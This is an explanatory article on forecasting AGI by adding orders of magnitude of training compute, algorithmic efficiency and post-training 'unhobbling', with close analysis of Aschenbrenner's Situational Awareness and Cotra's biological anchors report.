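# Counting orders of magnitude in AGI forecasts: compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling

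## What does it mean to count orders of magnitude of effective compute?

Counting orders of magnitude is a method of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI), especially the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the intellectual work people do. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs. Forecasters estimate how fast each input to AI models is growing, in OOMs per year, and add the rates. They then compare the total expected over the coming years with the total that separated two earlier models. They reason that if a certain number of OOMs turned a weak model into a strong one, the same number again should bring an improvement of about the same size. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "counting the OOMs" in June 2024 with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening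 essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. He used such a count there to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible.

Effective compute is usually defined as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little of that arithmetic a developer needs to get a given result.

### Training compute

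The forecasts concern large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

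The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per second, easily confused with it, is the speed of a chip.) Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. The research group Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, builds the total from the passes a model makes over its training examples. Each pass has a forward part, which runs the model on the example, and a backward part, which works out how to adjust the parameters. For language models Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the forward part at about two operations per parameter per token and the backward part at about four. That makes six, and so

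C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. Post-training is everything that comes after, such as tuning on human feedback or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that post-training teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful and honest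 assistant. Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, describes the many other training methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

### What ten times the compute buys

Extrapolating from compute requires a regular relation between compute and results. A scaling law from 2020 supplied one and made the approach credible. The law relates compute to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over every token in that text. Researchers also report loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

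Kaplan's team, then at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, trained language models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured the loss of each. The results lay close to a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss and C₀ is a constant from the fit. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found that this pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

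The formula explains why forecasters think in factors of ten. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP cuts loss by the same proportion as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second step takes a thousand times as much arithmetic. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relation is a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. Returns also diminish steeply, since halving the loss takes about a millionfold increase in compute, or six orders of magnitude.

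The 11% figure is historical and holds only for one family of models trained on one corpus, when the developer has plenty of data and picks the best model size for the budget. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constant C₀ depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no fundamental meaning. They also noted that the line must eventually bend, because nobody can predict the next word of every text with certainty and so loss cannot fall to zero. A later law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, accounts for this by giving the loss as a fixed floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as parameters grow and another that shrinks as data grow. Extra compute therefore reduces only the part of the loss above the floor. Different network designs also scale at different rates. The general pattern of smooth, predictable gains for each tenfold increase in compute has held up through these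 revisions, but no particular exponent has.

### Getting more from each operation

The usual count includes both growth in compute and improvements in training methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This can mean the compute for training a model or for running it afterwards, and efficiency in one can improve without improving in the other. The count of effective compute uses training efficiency.

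Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, showed how to measure gains in algorithmic efficiency. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on a standard set of photographs as the target, then counted the operations needed to train newer networks to reach it. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as many operations per pass. That is a gain of 1.6 orders of magnitude over seven years, or a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

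The 44-fold gain is less precise than it looks. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and that if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. In orders of magnitude, those are 1.5 and 1.6. Logarithms make such differences look small, which is part of their appeal for rough forecasting and also a reason to convert back to ordinary factors now and then.

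For language models, the gains come from better network designs, better data and better choices about how to allocate compute. Hoffmann's law is an example of the last. It implied a different split between parameters and data, and developers who adopted that split got better models from the same number of operations.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more general definition. Suppose an old method reaches some performance with compute C, and a new method reaches it with C / f. Then f is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method. An f of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute. Strictly, f is a function of C, because an improvement may give a larger gain in a large training run than in a small one, so a single multiplier is correct only at a stated amount of compute. Most forecasts use a constant f anyway.

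### Why the gains add

Write A for the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, with A = 1 on the date itself. Effective compute is then

E = C × A

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms. A developer using 2020 methods would have needed that much compute to train an equally good model. Training compute can in principle be measured directly, but effective compute cannot, because it depends on the reference date and on what counts as "equally good". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accordingly calls it a relative metric that is harder to measure than training compute.

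Taking logarithms to base ten turns the product into a sum:

log E = log C + log A

Orders of magnitude are base-10 logarithms, so when factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation of this kind. The compute in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which implies a factor of 25 from better algorithms. In orders of magnitude, that is about 5.5 from compute plus 1.4 from algorithms, or 6.9 in total.

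Forecasts apply the same sum to rates of growth. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Effective compute then grows by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 order of magnitude a year, or tenfold. Over four years it grows by four orders, a factor of 10,000, with compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of 100. With the 2020 exponent and no floor on the loss, that would lower pretraining loss by 37%. Neither formula predicts how much more a model can do with 37% less loss.

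Small errors in the growth rates become large errors in effective compute because the rates are in an exponent. If both rates are 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the four-year total is 3.2 orders instead of 4. Effective compute then grows by a factor of about 1,600 instead of 10,000, less than a sixth as much.

Published estimates give growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude. The base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor is the number of orders of magnitude per year. A doubling time of T months is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T).

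| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 81× |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 256× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 625× |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | about 1,300× |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10,000× |

All but the last of these rates appear in the literature. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (November 2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The other three rates are estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency. A blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists several, including about threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues and "maybe ~4x/year" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who offered it as a guess. The sixfold figure is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers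 at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Threefold and sixfold annual growth differ by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which compounds to a factor of 16 after four years.

A single estimate can be even more uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law with an added yearly efficiency gain to more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, which is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 1.8 orders a year down to 0.16, though they are sceptical of the fast end. Compounding their central estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Multiplied by a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute, that makes effective compute grow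 22-billion-fold. The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues did not directly observe an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

### A possible third term

Ho and colleagues' measures of C and A explicitly exclude improvements made to a model after pretraining, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Pretraining loss cannot reflect these gains either because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

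*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Vladimir Ivanov, 2026) estimates that roughly half the pace of improvement in open-weight reasoning models came from gains that perplexity doesn't measure. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and anyone can download their parameters. Ivanov compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. With the base model's perplexity held fixed, scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

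An obvious remedy is to give post-training its own factor, U, and write E = C × A × U, so that the orders of magnitude in U are added to the sum. Whether they belong there is disputed. Adding them makes sense only if one number can measure improvements as different as a friendlier chat manner and a longer chain of reasoning, without double-counting anything already in C or A. Aschenbrenner, who named these gains "unhobbling", thought they were about as large as the other two but hard to put on the same scale, and he left them out of his numerical total. Other forecasters have estimated these gains and included them in their totals.

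## How did the essay Situational Awareness project AGI by 2027?

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expects effective compute to grow about as much from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so each period is roughly four years long. GPT-2 could barely string sentences together and GPT-4 could ace school exams, so he expects another leap of that size to produce models that rival PhDs and other experts. By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He allows that robotics might take longer.

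### The two counts

Situational Awareness measures past growth in training compute using Epoch AI's estimates: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. It rounds the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to 2 orders of magnitude and the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to between 1.5 and 2. The total is 3.5 to 4 orders, or 3,000 to 10,000 times more compute. Dividing the figures directly gives 2,000 times at the low end, or 3.3 orders. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which is about 5,400 times the compute for GPT-2 and well within the essay's range.

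He then adds 1 to 2 orders of magnitude for algorithmic efficiency. Four years at his trend rate of half an order of magnitude a year would give 2. He sets the low end at 1 because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and because OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, which may have left only about two years for new methods to accumulate.

Aschenbrenner thinks 2 more orders of magnitude of training compute are "very likely" by the end of 2027, on a computing cluster that costs tens of billions of dollars. He calls 3 orders "plausible", on a cluster that costs $100 billion or more. For algorithmic efficiency, he expects a gain of 1 to 3 orders, with a best guess of 2. He thinks efficiency gains will get harder to find, but expects the laboratories' growing spending on research to make up for it. The high end allows for a breakthrough comparable to the transformer, the network design that all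 the GPT models use, which he values very roughly at a factor of ten.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders | 2 to 3 orders |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 orders | 1 to 3 orders, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5 to 6 orders | 3 to 6 orders, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (no number) | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |
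| Ability, by his comparison | from preschooler to smart high-schooler | from smart high-schooler to expert |

The two columns have similar totals but different breakdowns. About half of the past growth in compute came in a single year, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI moved from a fairly small experiment to a run that used a whole data centre. Aschenbrenner calls this an unusual overhang and does not expect it to recur. His projection therefore relies more on algorithms, which account for 2 of the 5 orders of magnitude in his best guess.

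### Where the fifth order comes from

Situational Awareness projects, as its headline figure, another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute over four years, or 5 orders of magnitude. Its trend lines for compute and algorithmic efficiency, at half an order of magnitude a year each, add up to only 4 orders over that period, a 10,000-fold increase.

Aschenbrenner does not explain the difference, but it almost certainly comes from training compute. His best guess for efficiency is 2 orders of magnitude, which matches four years of the trend. A total of 5 therefore requires 3 orders from compute, which is the top of his range and which he calls only plausible. Compute would have to grow by 0.75 orders a year (a factor of 5.6) instead of 0.5 (a factor of 3.2), somewhat faster than the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020.

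His evidence for the third order is a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster. In a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he writes that this cluster was planned for 2028. A table in that chapter gives the largest training cluster 2 orders more compute than GPT-4's in about 2026 and 3 orders more in about 2028. On that schedule, the cluster that supplies the fifth order arrives at or after the end of the forecast, and a model would still have to be trained on it.

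A more charitable reading reaches 5 orders by counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training and the cluster table starts. The end of 2027 is five years and four months later. At half an order a year, compute would grow by about 2.7 orders, and if efficiency grew at the same rate from the same date, the total would be 5.3. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 leaves almost 4.8 years, which at the combined rate of one order a year gives almost 4.8 orders. On this reading, the trends yield about 5 orders and only the phrase "four years" is wrong. This does not fit his best guess of 2 orders for efficiency, but it makes 5 orders by the end of 2027 a less aggressive forecast than the four-year arithmetic suggests.

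The fifth order matters because of the comparison he builds on it. By his count, at least 4.5 orders separate GPT-2 from GPT-4. An increase of 5 orders is a second leap of about that size, whereas 4 orders would fall short of even the lowest estimate of the first leap. At the bottom of his range, 3 orders, growth would be about thirty times too small. The same goes for his most vivid illustration, that a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of GPT-4's level in a minute. If the original run took three months, or about 130,000 minutes, an increase of 5 orders cuts it to a little over one minute and an increase of 4 orders to 13. (He admits that the picture ignores limits on how far a training run can be split across chips.)

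### Unhobbling is outside the total

Aschenbrenner sets out to trace gains from training compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling "in units of effective compute". He doesn't measure unhobbling this way, however, and judges only that its gains are "at least on a roughly similar magnitude". His graph of effective compute covers only base models, and he labels unhobbling "not pictured" in the caption. His estimate of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of 5 (a factor of 100,000), also excludes unhobbling.

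Aschenbrenner cites multipliers for particular unhobbling techniques, including a survey by Epoch AI that found typical gains of 5 to 30 times, but he does not add them up. Taken literally, his phrase "similar magnitude" would have added a couple of orders of magnitude or more to his total. Instead, he describes how the product will change. Tuning on human feedback and similar methods turned base models into chatbots. He expects the next round to turn chatbots into agents, and eventually into a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, reads its documents, uses a computer as an employee would and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He thinks this requires models to absorb a company's context the way a new hire does, to think productively for far longer than the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could manage, and to operate ordinary software.

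These changes are essential to the forecast, since a model that only answers questions in a chat window could not do an AI researcher's job, however good its answers. Aschenbrenner suggests that an AI remote worker might not need a base model much better than GPT-4. If he is right, much of the progress towards automating ordinary office work would come from the gains he did not measure, and the 5 orders of magnitude would matter mainly for raising the worker's ability to expert level. Someone could therefore accept every number in his table and still doubt AGI by 2027, or expect capable agents by then without accepting the fifth order of magnitude.

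### The evidence for half an order of efficiency a year

Outsiders can find signs of developers' compute budgets in chip orders and construction sites, but algorithmic improvements are much harder to see because the leading companies stopped publishing them. Aschenbrenner therefore relies on long-run trends in published research to estimate algorithmic efficiency. He considers the best data to be from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers tested image recognition for a decade.

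Aschenbrenner's source is *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, the number of images it trained on and its year of publication. They compared the effects of publication year and compute to estimate how much more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. That is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a 40-fold gain over four years, compared with the 100-fold gain that Aschenbrenner reads from the chart. The uncertainty in their estimate is much larger than this gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 4,000-fold and 4-fold over four years.

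Estimates of how much compute newer methods save depend partly on the performance target. The savings seem small for an easy target, which early models could reach with modestly more compute, but look enormous for a hard one, which early models might never have reached with any realistic amount. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the pace Hernandez and Brown found, using AlexNet's accuracy as the target, could have varied about tenfold with an easier or harder one.

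For language models, which are closer to the subject of the forecast, Aschenbrenner cites Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI as showing a similar trend of about half an order of magnitude a year, with wider error bars. Their preferred statistical model gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or 0.43 orders a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over four years, that interval amounts to 1.0 to 3.2 orders, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3. The central estimate gives 1.7 orders, a little under his best guess.

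Two of their other findings fit his account less well. He calls algorithmic progress "probably a similarly important driver" to compute, but Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to scaling and only 5% to 40% to algorithms. They also estimate that the transformer, invented in 2017, before GPT-2, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or a fifth of all the algorithmic gains in the nine years they studied. A trend that includes such an invention may overstate progress in a period without one, although Ho and colleagues saw no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared.

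Of the specific improvements Aschenbrenner cites between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest with a clear number is the Chinchilla scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. He estimates that its better balance between model size and data improved efficiency by a factor of 3 or more, and Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 2 to 4, depending on model size. This is good evidence that algorithmic efficiency did improve in those years, since this correction alone supplied about half an order of magnitude. It is weaker evidence about future gains, because developers can correct that imbalance only once.

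Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of efficiency growth, including those from ImageNet and language-model pretraining, and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. The lowest estimate, far below the rest, comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which researchers retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier compute. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. The remaining factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, or 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, came from changes that would have helped at any scale. If that result holds for today's models, efficiency would not keep improving by half an order of magnitude a year once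 compute stopped growing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Orders per year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's trend | training efficiency of frontier models | 0.50 | 100× |
| Ho and colleagues | language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 0.43 | 52× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image recognition, from 2012 | 0.40 | 40× |
| Tadepalli's pooled rate | four estimates, half the weight on inference | 0.40 | 40× |
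| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 0.23 | 8× |

Half an order of magnitude a year is therefore a fair, if generous, rounding of the more recent estimates. Using 0.4 instead would lower the four-year total by 0.4 orders, less than the full order that depends on the $100 billion cluster.

### What falling prices can show

*Situational Awareness* charts the cost of getting about half the questions right on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Aschenbrenner concludes that efficiency improved by nearly 3 orders of magnitude, or nearly 1,000 times, in less than two years. That is at least 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, three times the trend he adopts.

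He builds the figure from two steps. Minerva, a Google model from 2022, scored 50% by answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. GPT-4 got a similar score without the repetition, at a twentieth of the cost by his estimate. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 55% in 2024 at a price per token 57 to 85 times lower than GPT-4's. He counts this as a factor of 30, in case the newer model used more tokens per answer. Multiplying 20 by 30 gives 600, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, which he rounds up to 1,000. He deliberately made the estimate cautious at each step.

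These are prices for running a model, but the forecast depends on the compute needed to train one. Aschenbrenner writes that inference efficiency "may or may not correspond to training efficiency improvements", and he repeats the caveat in his footnotes. He argues, however, that many improvements help with both. For instance, a method that gets the same performance from fewer parameters reduces the arithmetic needed to train and run a model, because both are proportional to the number of parameters.

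He also uses the price of running GPT-4 to estimate how much better algorithms added to effective compute. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at release as GPT-3 had, despite being much better. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer with 100 times the effective compute should make the model 10 times larger, so the number of parameters grows by half as many orders of magnitude as effective compute does. The price of running the model should rise with its size. Since the price stayed flat, he infers that better algorithms cancelled the rise and supplied about half of the growth in effective compute. Physical compute grew by 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude between the two models, so algorithms would have contributed another 1.5 to 2. In the footnote he calls the calculation "very naive", noting that some optimisations make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, and that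 some training improvements leave its size unchanged.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to algorithms. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of algorithms, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, since a model with cheap tokens may use many more of them. Among models that offered the best score at their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. They then looked only at models with downloadable parameters. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 per year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the remaining factor was 3.2 per year (90% confidence interval: 1.5 to 6.8), which they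 attribute to algorithms.

A factor of 3.2 is half an order of magnitude, the same as Aschenbrenner's trend. The adjusted price data therefore support his modest assumption rather than the dramatic chart, though the data and the chart cover different years, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that prices may have fallen faster early on. Their result also depends on which models are included. When they included every open-weight model instead of only the best value at each moment, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, meaning the cost of achieving a given score rose slightly.

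Even the adjusted figure overlaps with the forecast's separate count of training compute. A developer can make a small model that is cheaper to run by using extra compute to train it for unusually long, or by training it on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). Tadepalli cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude of additional training compute can save about one order of magnitude of compute in use. The forecast already counts that additional training compute, so attributing the whole price fall to algorithmic efficiency counts it twice.

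### From orders of magnitude to school ages

A factor of 100,000 doesn't by itself imply AGI, so Aschenbrenner relates it to what models can do by comparing them with children. He likens GPT-2, which struggled to count to five, to a preschooler; GPT-3, which could write short marketing copy and do basic arithmetic, to an elementary-school pupil; and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child, so AI that matched a high-schooler in 2023 should match an expert by 2027.

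Aschenbrenner has firmer evidence that abilities rise with scale. The best models went from about 5% on MATH in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024, far ahead of what professional forecasters had predicted. OpenAI found a smooth trend in GPT-4's success on coding problems across six orders of magnitude of compute, once it chose a suitable measure. These results make it reasonable to expect large improvements from another five orders of magnitude. They do not establish that the improvement from high-schooler to expert is as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, because school levels are not equal units of ability.

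The scaling law does not provide the missing unit of ability. With the 2020 exponent and no floor on loss, 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute cut pretraining loss by 44%, and the next 5 cut the remaining loss by another 44%. The second reduction is proportionally equal to the first but only a little more than half as large in absolute terms. Whether ability tracks the proportional or the absolute reduction is an empirical question, and the comparison with children depends on an assumption about which.

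The comparison also includes gains from unhobbling, which the 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude leave out. GPT-2 was a base model, whereas the GPT-4 that passed exams and fixed code had been through post-training, so some of the distance between preschooler and high-schooler is due to unhobbling. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this when he adds "major 'unhobbling' gains" to the past count. Another 5 orders would therefore not be enough for a second leap of the same size unless post-training also improved as much as before.

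In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) rejects the essay's starting point, which compares the models of the time to a high-schooler. He argues that a competent high-schooler could do many jobs that those models could not, and could "almost certainly be trusted not to invent fake cases" in a legal brief. The models could also do things that few teenagers can, such as write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. He thinks that putting people and models on one axis hides the differences that limit what models can do. Many of his examples have aged badly, as has his claim that language models cannot reason, but his objection to the single axis still holds. If a model is far above a high-schooler in some tasks and far below in others, its average level does not determine when it can do a whole job, because the job may depend on its weakest ability.

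Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" and GPT-4 "somewhat uneven", though he attributes most of the unevenness to hobbling. He says the forecast could fail if developers run out of training data, the trend lines break, or unhobbling stalls and leaves the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He also allows for a breakthrough that would bring AGI earlier. Kannegieter complains that much more definite headline claims overshadow these qualifications, and he is partly right. Aschenbrenner opens the essay by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which his numbers can support. But near the end, just before the paragraph on large error bars, he writes that "We are on course for AGI by 2027", which treats his best guess as the expected course of events.

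In the next chapter, Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems able to do AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress comes to 5 orders of magnitude. He equates this with another jump like the one from preschooler to high-schooler, this time from AGI to superintelligence. No human age corresponds to superintelligence, so the analogy cannot be checked there, even loosely.

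### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner argues that a forecaster should spread the probability of AGI over orders of magnitude of effective compute, then work out when the world will pass through each of them, because he thinks the uncertainty is about how much effective compute AGI requires. He used to think that giving so much weight to a few years in this decade was a fallacy, and that an honest forecaster should spread the probability over many decades.

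The conversion is a multiplication:

probability per year = probability per order × orders per year

Suppose that in 2023 someone thinks AGI needs between 0 and 20 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, with every amount equally likely, so that each order carries 5% of the probability. If effective compute grows by one order a year until 2030 and a quarter of an order a year afterwards, the chance that AGI arrives is 5% in each year up to 2030 and 1.25% in each year after that. The most likely years all fall before 2030, even though the total chance by then is only 35% and the median date is 2042. A more optimistic forecaster with a range of 0 to 10 orders would have a median of 2028, 14 years earlier, but would also put the most likely years before 2030. Aschenbrenner claims only that reasonable people can differ about the median, but that the most likely year should be late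 in the 2020s.

Epoch AI built an interactive forecasting model on the same principle. It combines an uncertain estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI with projections of investment, hardware and algorithms to produce a probability for each date.

The argument depends on growth slowing down, and Aschenbrenner gives a reason for each input. Spending on a single cluster can rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions or a trillion, but after that it can grow only as fast as the economy. At 2% a year, that adds less than a tenth of an order of magnitude per decade. Chips have improved quickly because designers specialised them for AI and moved to less precise number formats, changes they can make only once. Research on algorithms has benefited from a rapid influx of money and talent, which must level off when most of the suitable people already work in the field. He expects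 more than 10 orders of magnitude of growth this decade, then a "slow slog" from the early 2030s. Moore's law in its prime delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade. If this burst of growth does not produce AGI, it could be a long way off, which is what he means by "bust".

The reasoning about orders of magnitude is sound as far as it goes, and it corrects the mistake of treating time itself as the source of progress. But it yields a date in the 2020s only for people who already think there is a fair chance that the next several orders will be enough. Someone convinced that AGI needs at least 12 orders beyond GPT-4 would put almost no probability on AGI before 2030. The method is also little help to someone who thinks AGI depends on an idea that more compute will not supply, because that person is uncertain about how long the research will take.

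The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner extrapolates to a cluster in about 2030 that costs over $1 trillion and draws 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. A study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, quoted on the website Human Progress, found that the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. On that trend, the largest machine of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts, about what Aschenbrenner projected for 2028. Slower growth would leave room to expand after 2030, so the years of rapid growth, and the chance of reaching AGI during them, would extend into the next decade.

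## Which other forecasts add up the same gains?

Others had used effective compute to forecast advanced AI before Aschenbrenner. Ajeya Cotra did so in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and several later forecasts build on hers. These forecasts differ in which gains they include and in the growth rates they use, but they differ even more in their methods for estimating how much effective compute AGI needs.

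### The biological anchors

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, then worked out when a company could afford that much. She warned when she released the report that its numbers were "very much in flux". The date depends on spending on the largest training run, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency. Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar is training compute, so this is C × A again, with C split into two factors. Cotra has no separate term for post-training.

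The compute requirement is the speculative part. Cotra treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and tries to estimate that amount. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her steps in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, give or take two orders of magnitude. Cotra assumes that artificial networks are somewhat less efficient than evolved ones, so she settles on 10¹⁶. At about ten operations per parameter, such a network has 10¹⁵ parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Scaling laws then give the compute needed to train it, but the answer depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. She also tries some quite different analogies and gives each one a weight.

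| Anchor | FLOP needed, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Computation in one human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Computation in all animal brains over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome implies | 10³³ | 10% |

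The weights add up to 90%, and the estimates span 17 orders of magnitude. The childhood figure is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, which did not transform the world. The evolution figure is calculated as if every animal that ever lived were a nematode worm. Cotra combined the anchors and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gathers the growth rates that Cotra used. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025, then every two years until 2040. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. If prices fell at that rate throughout, effective compute would grow by a little over 0.8 orders of magnitude a year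 before 2025, with 0.6 of that coming from spending. After 2025, spending would add only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and total growth would fall to about 0.4, which means effective compute would multiply by about 2.5 each year.

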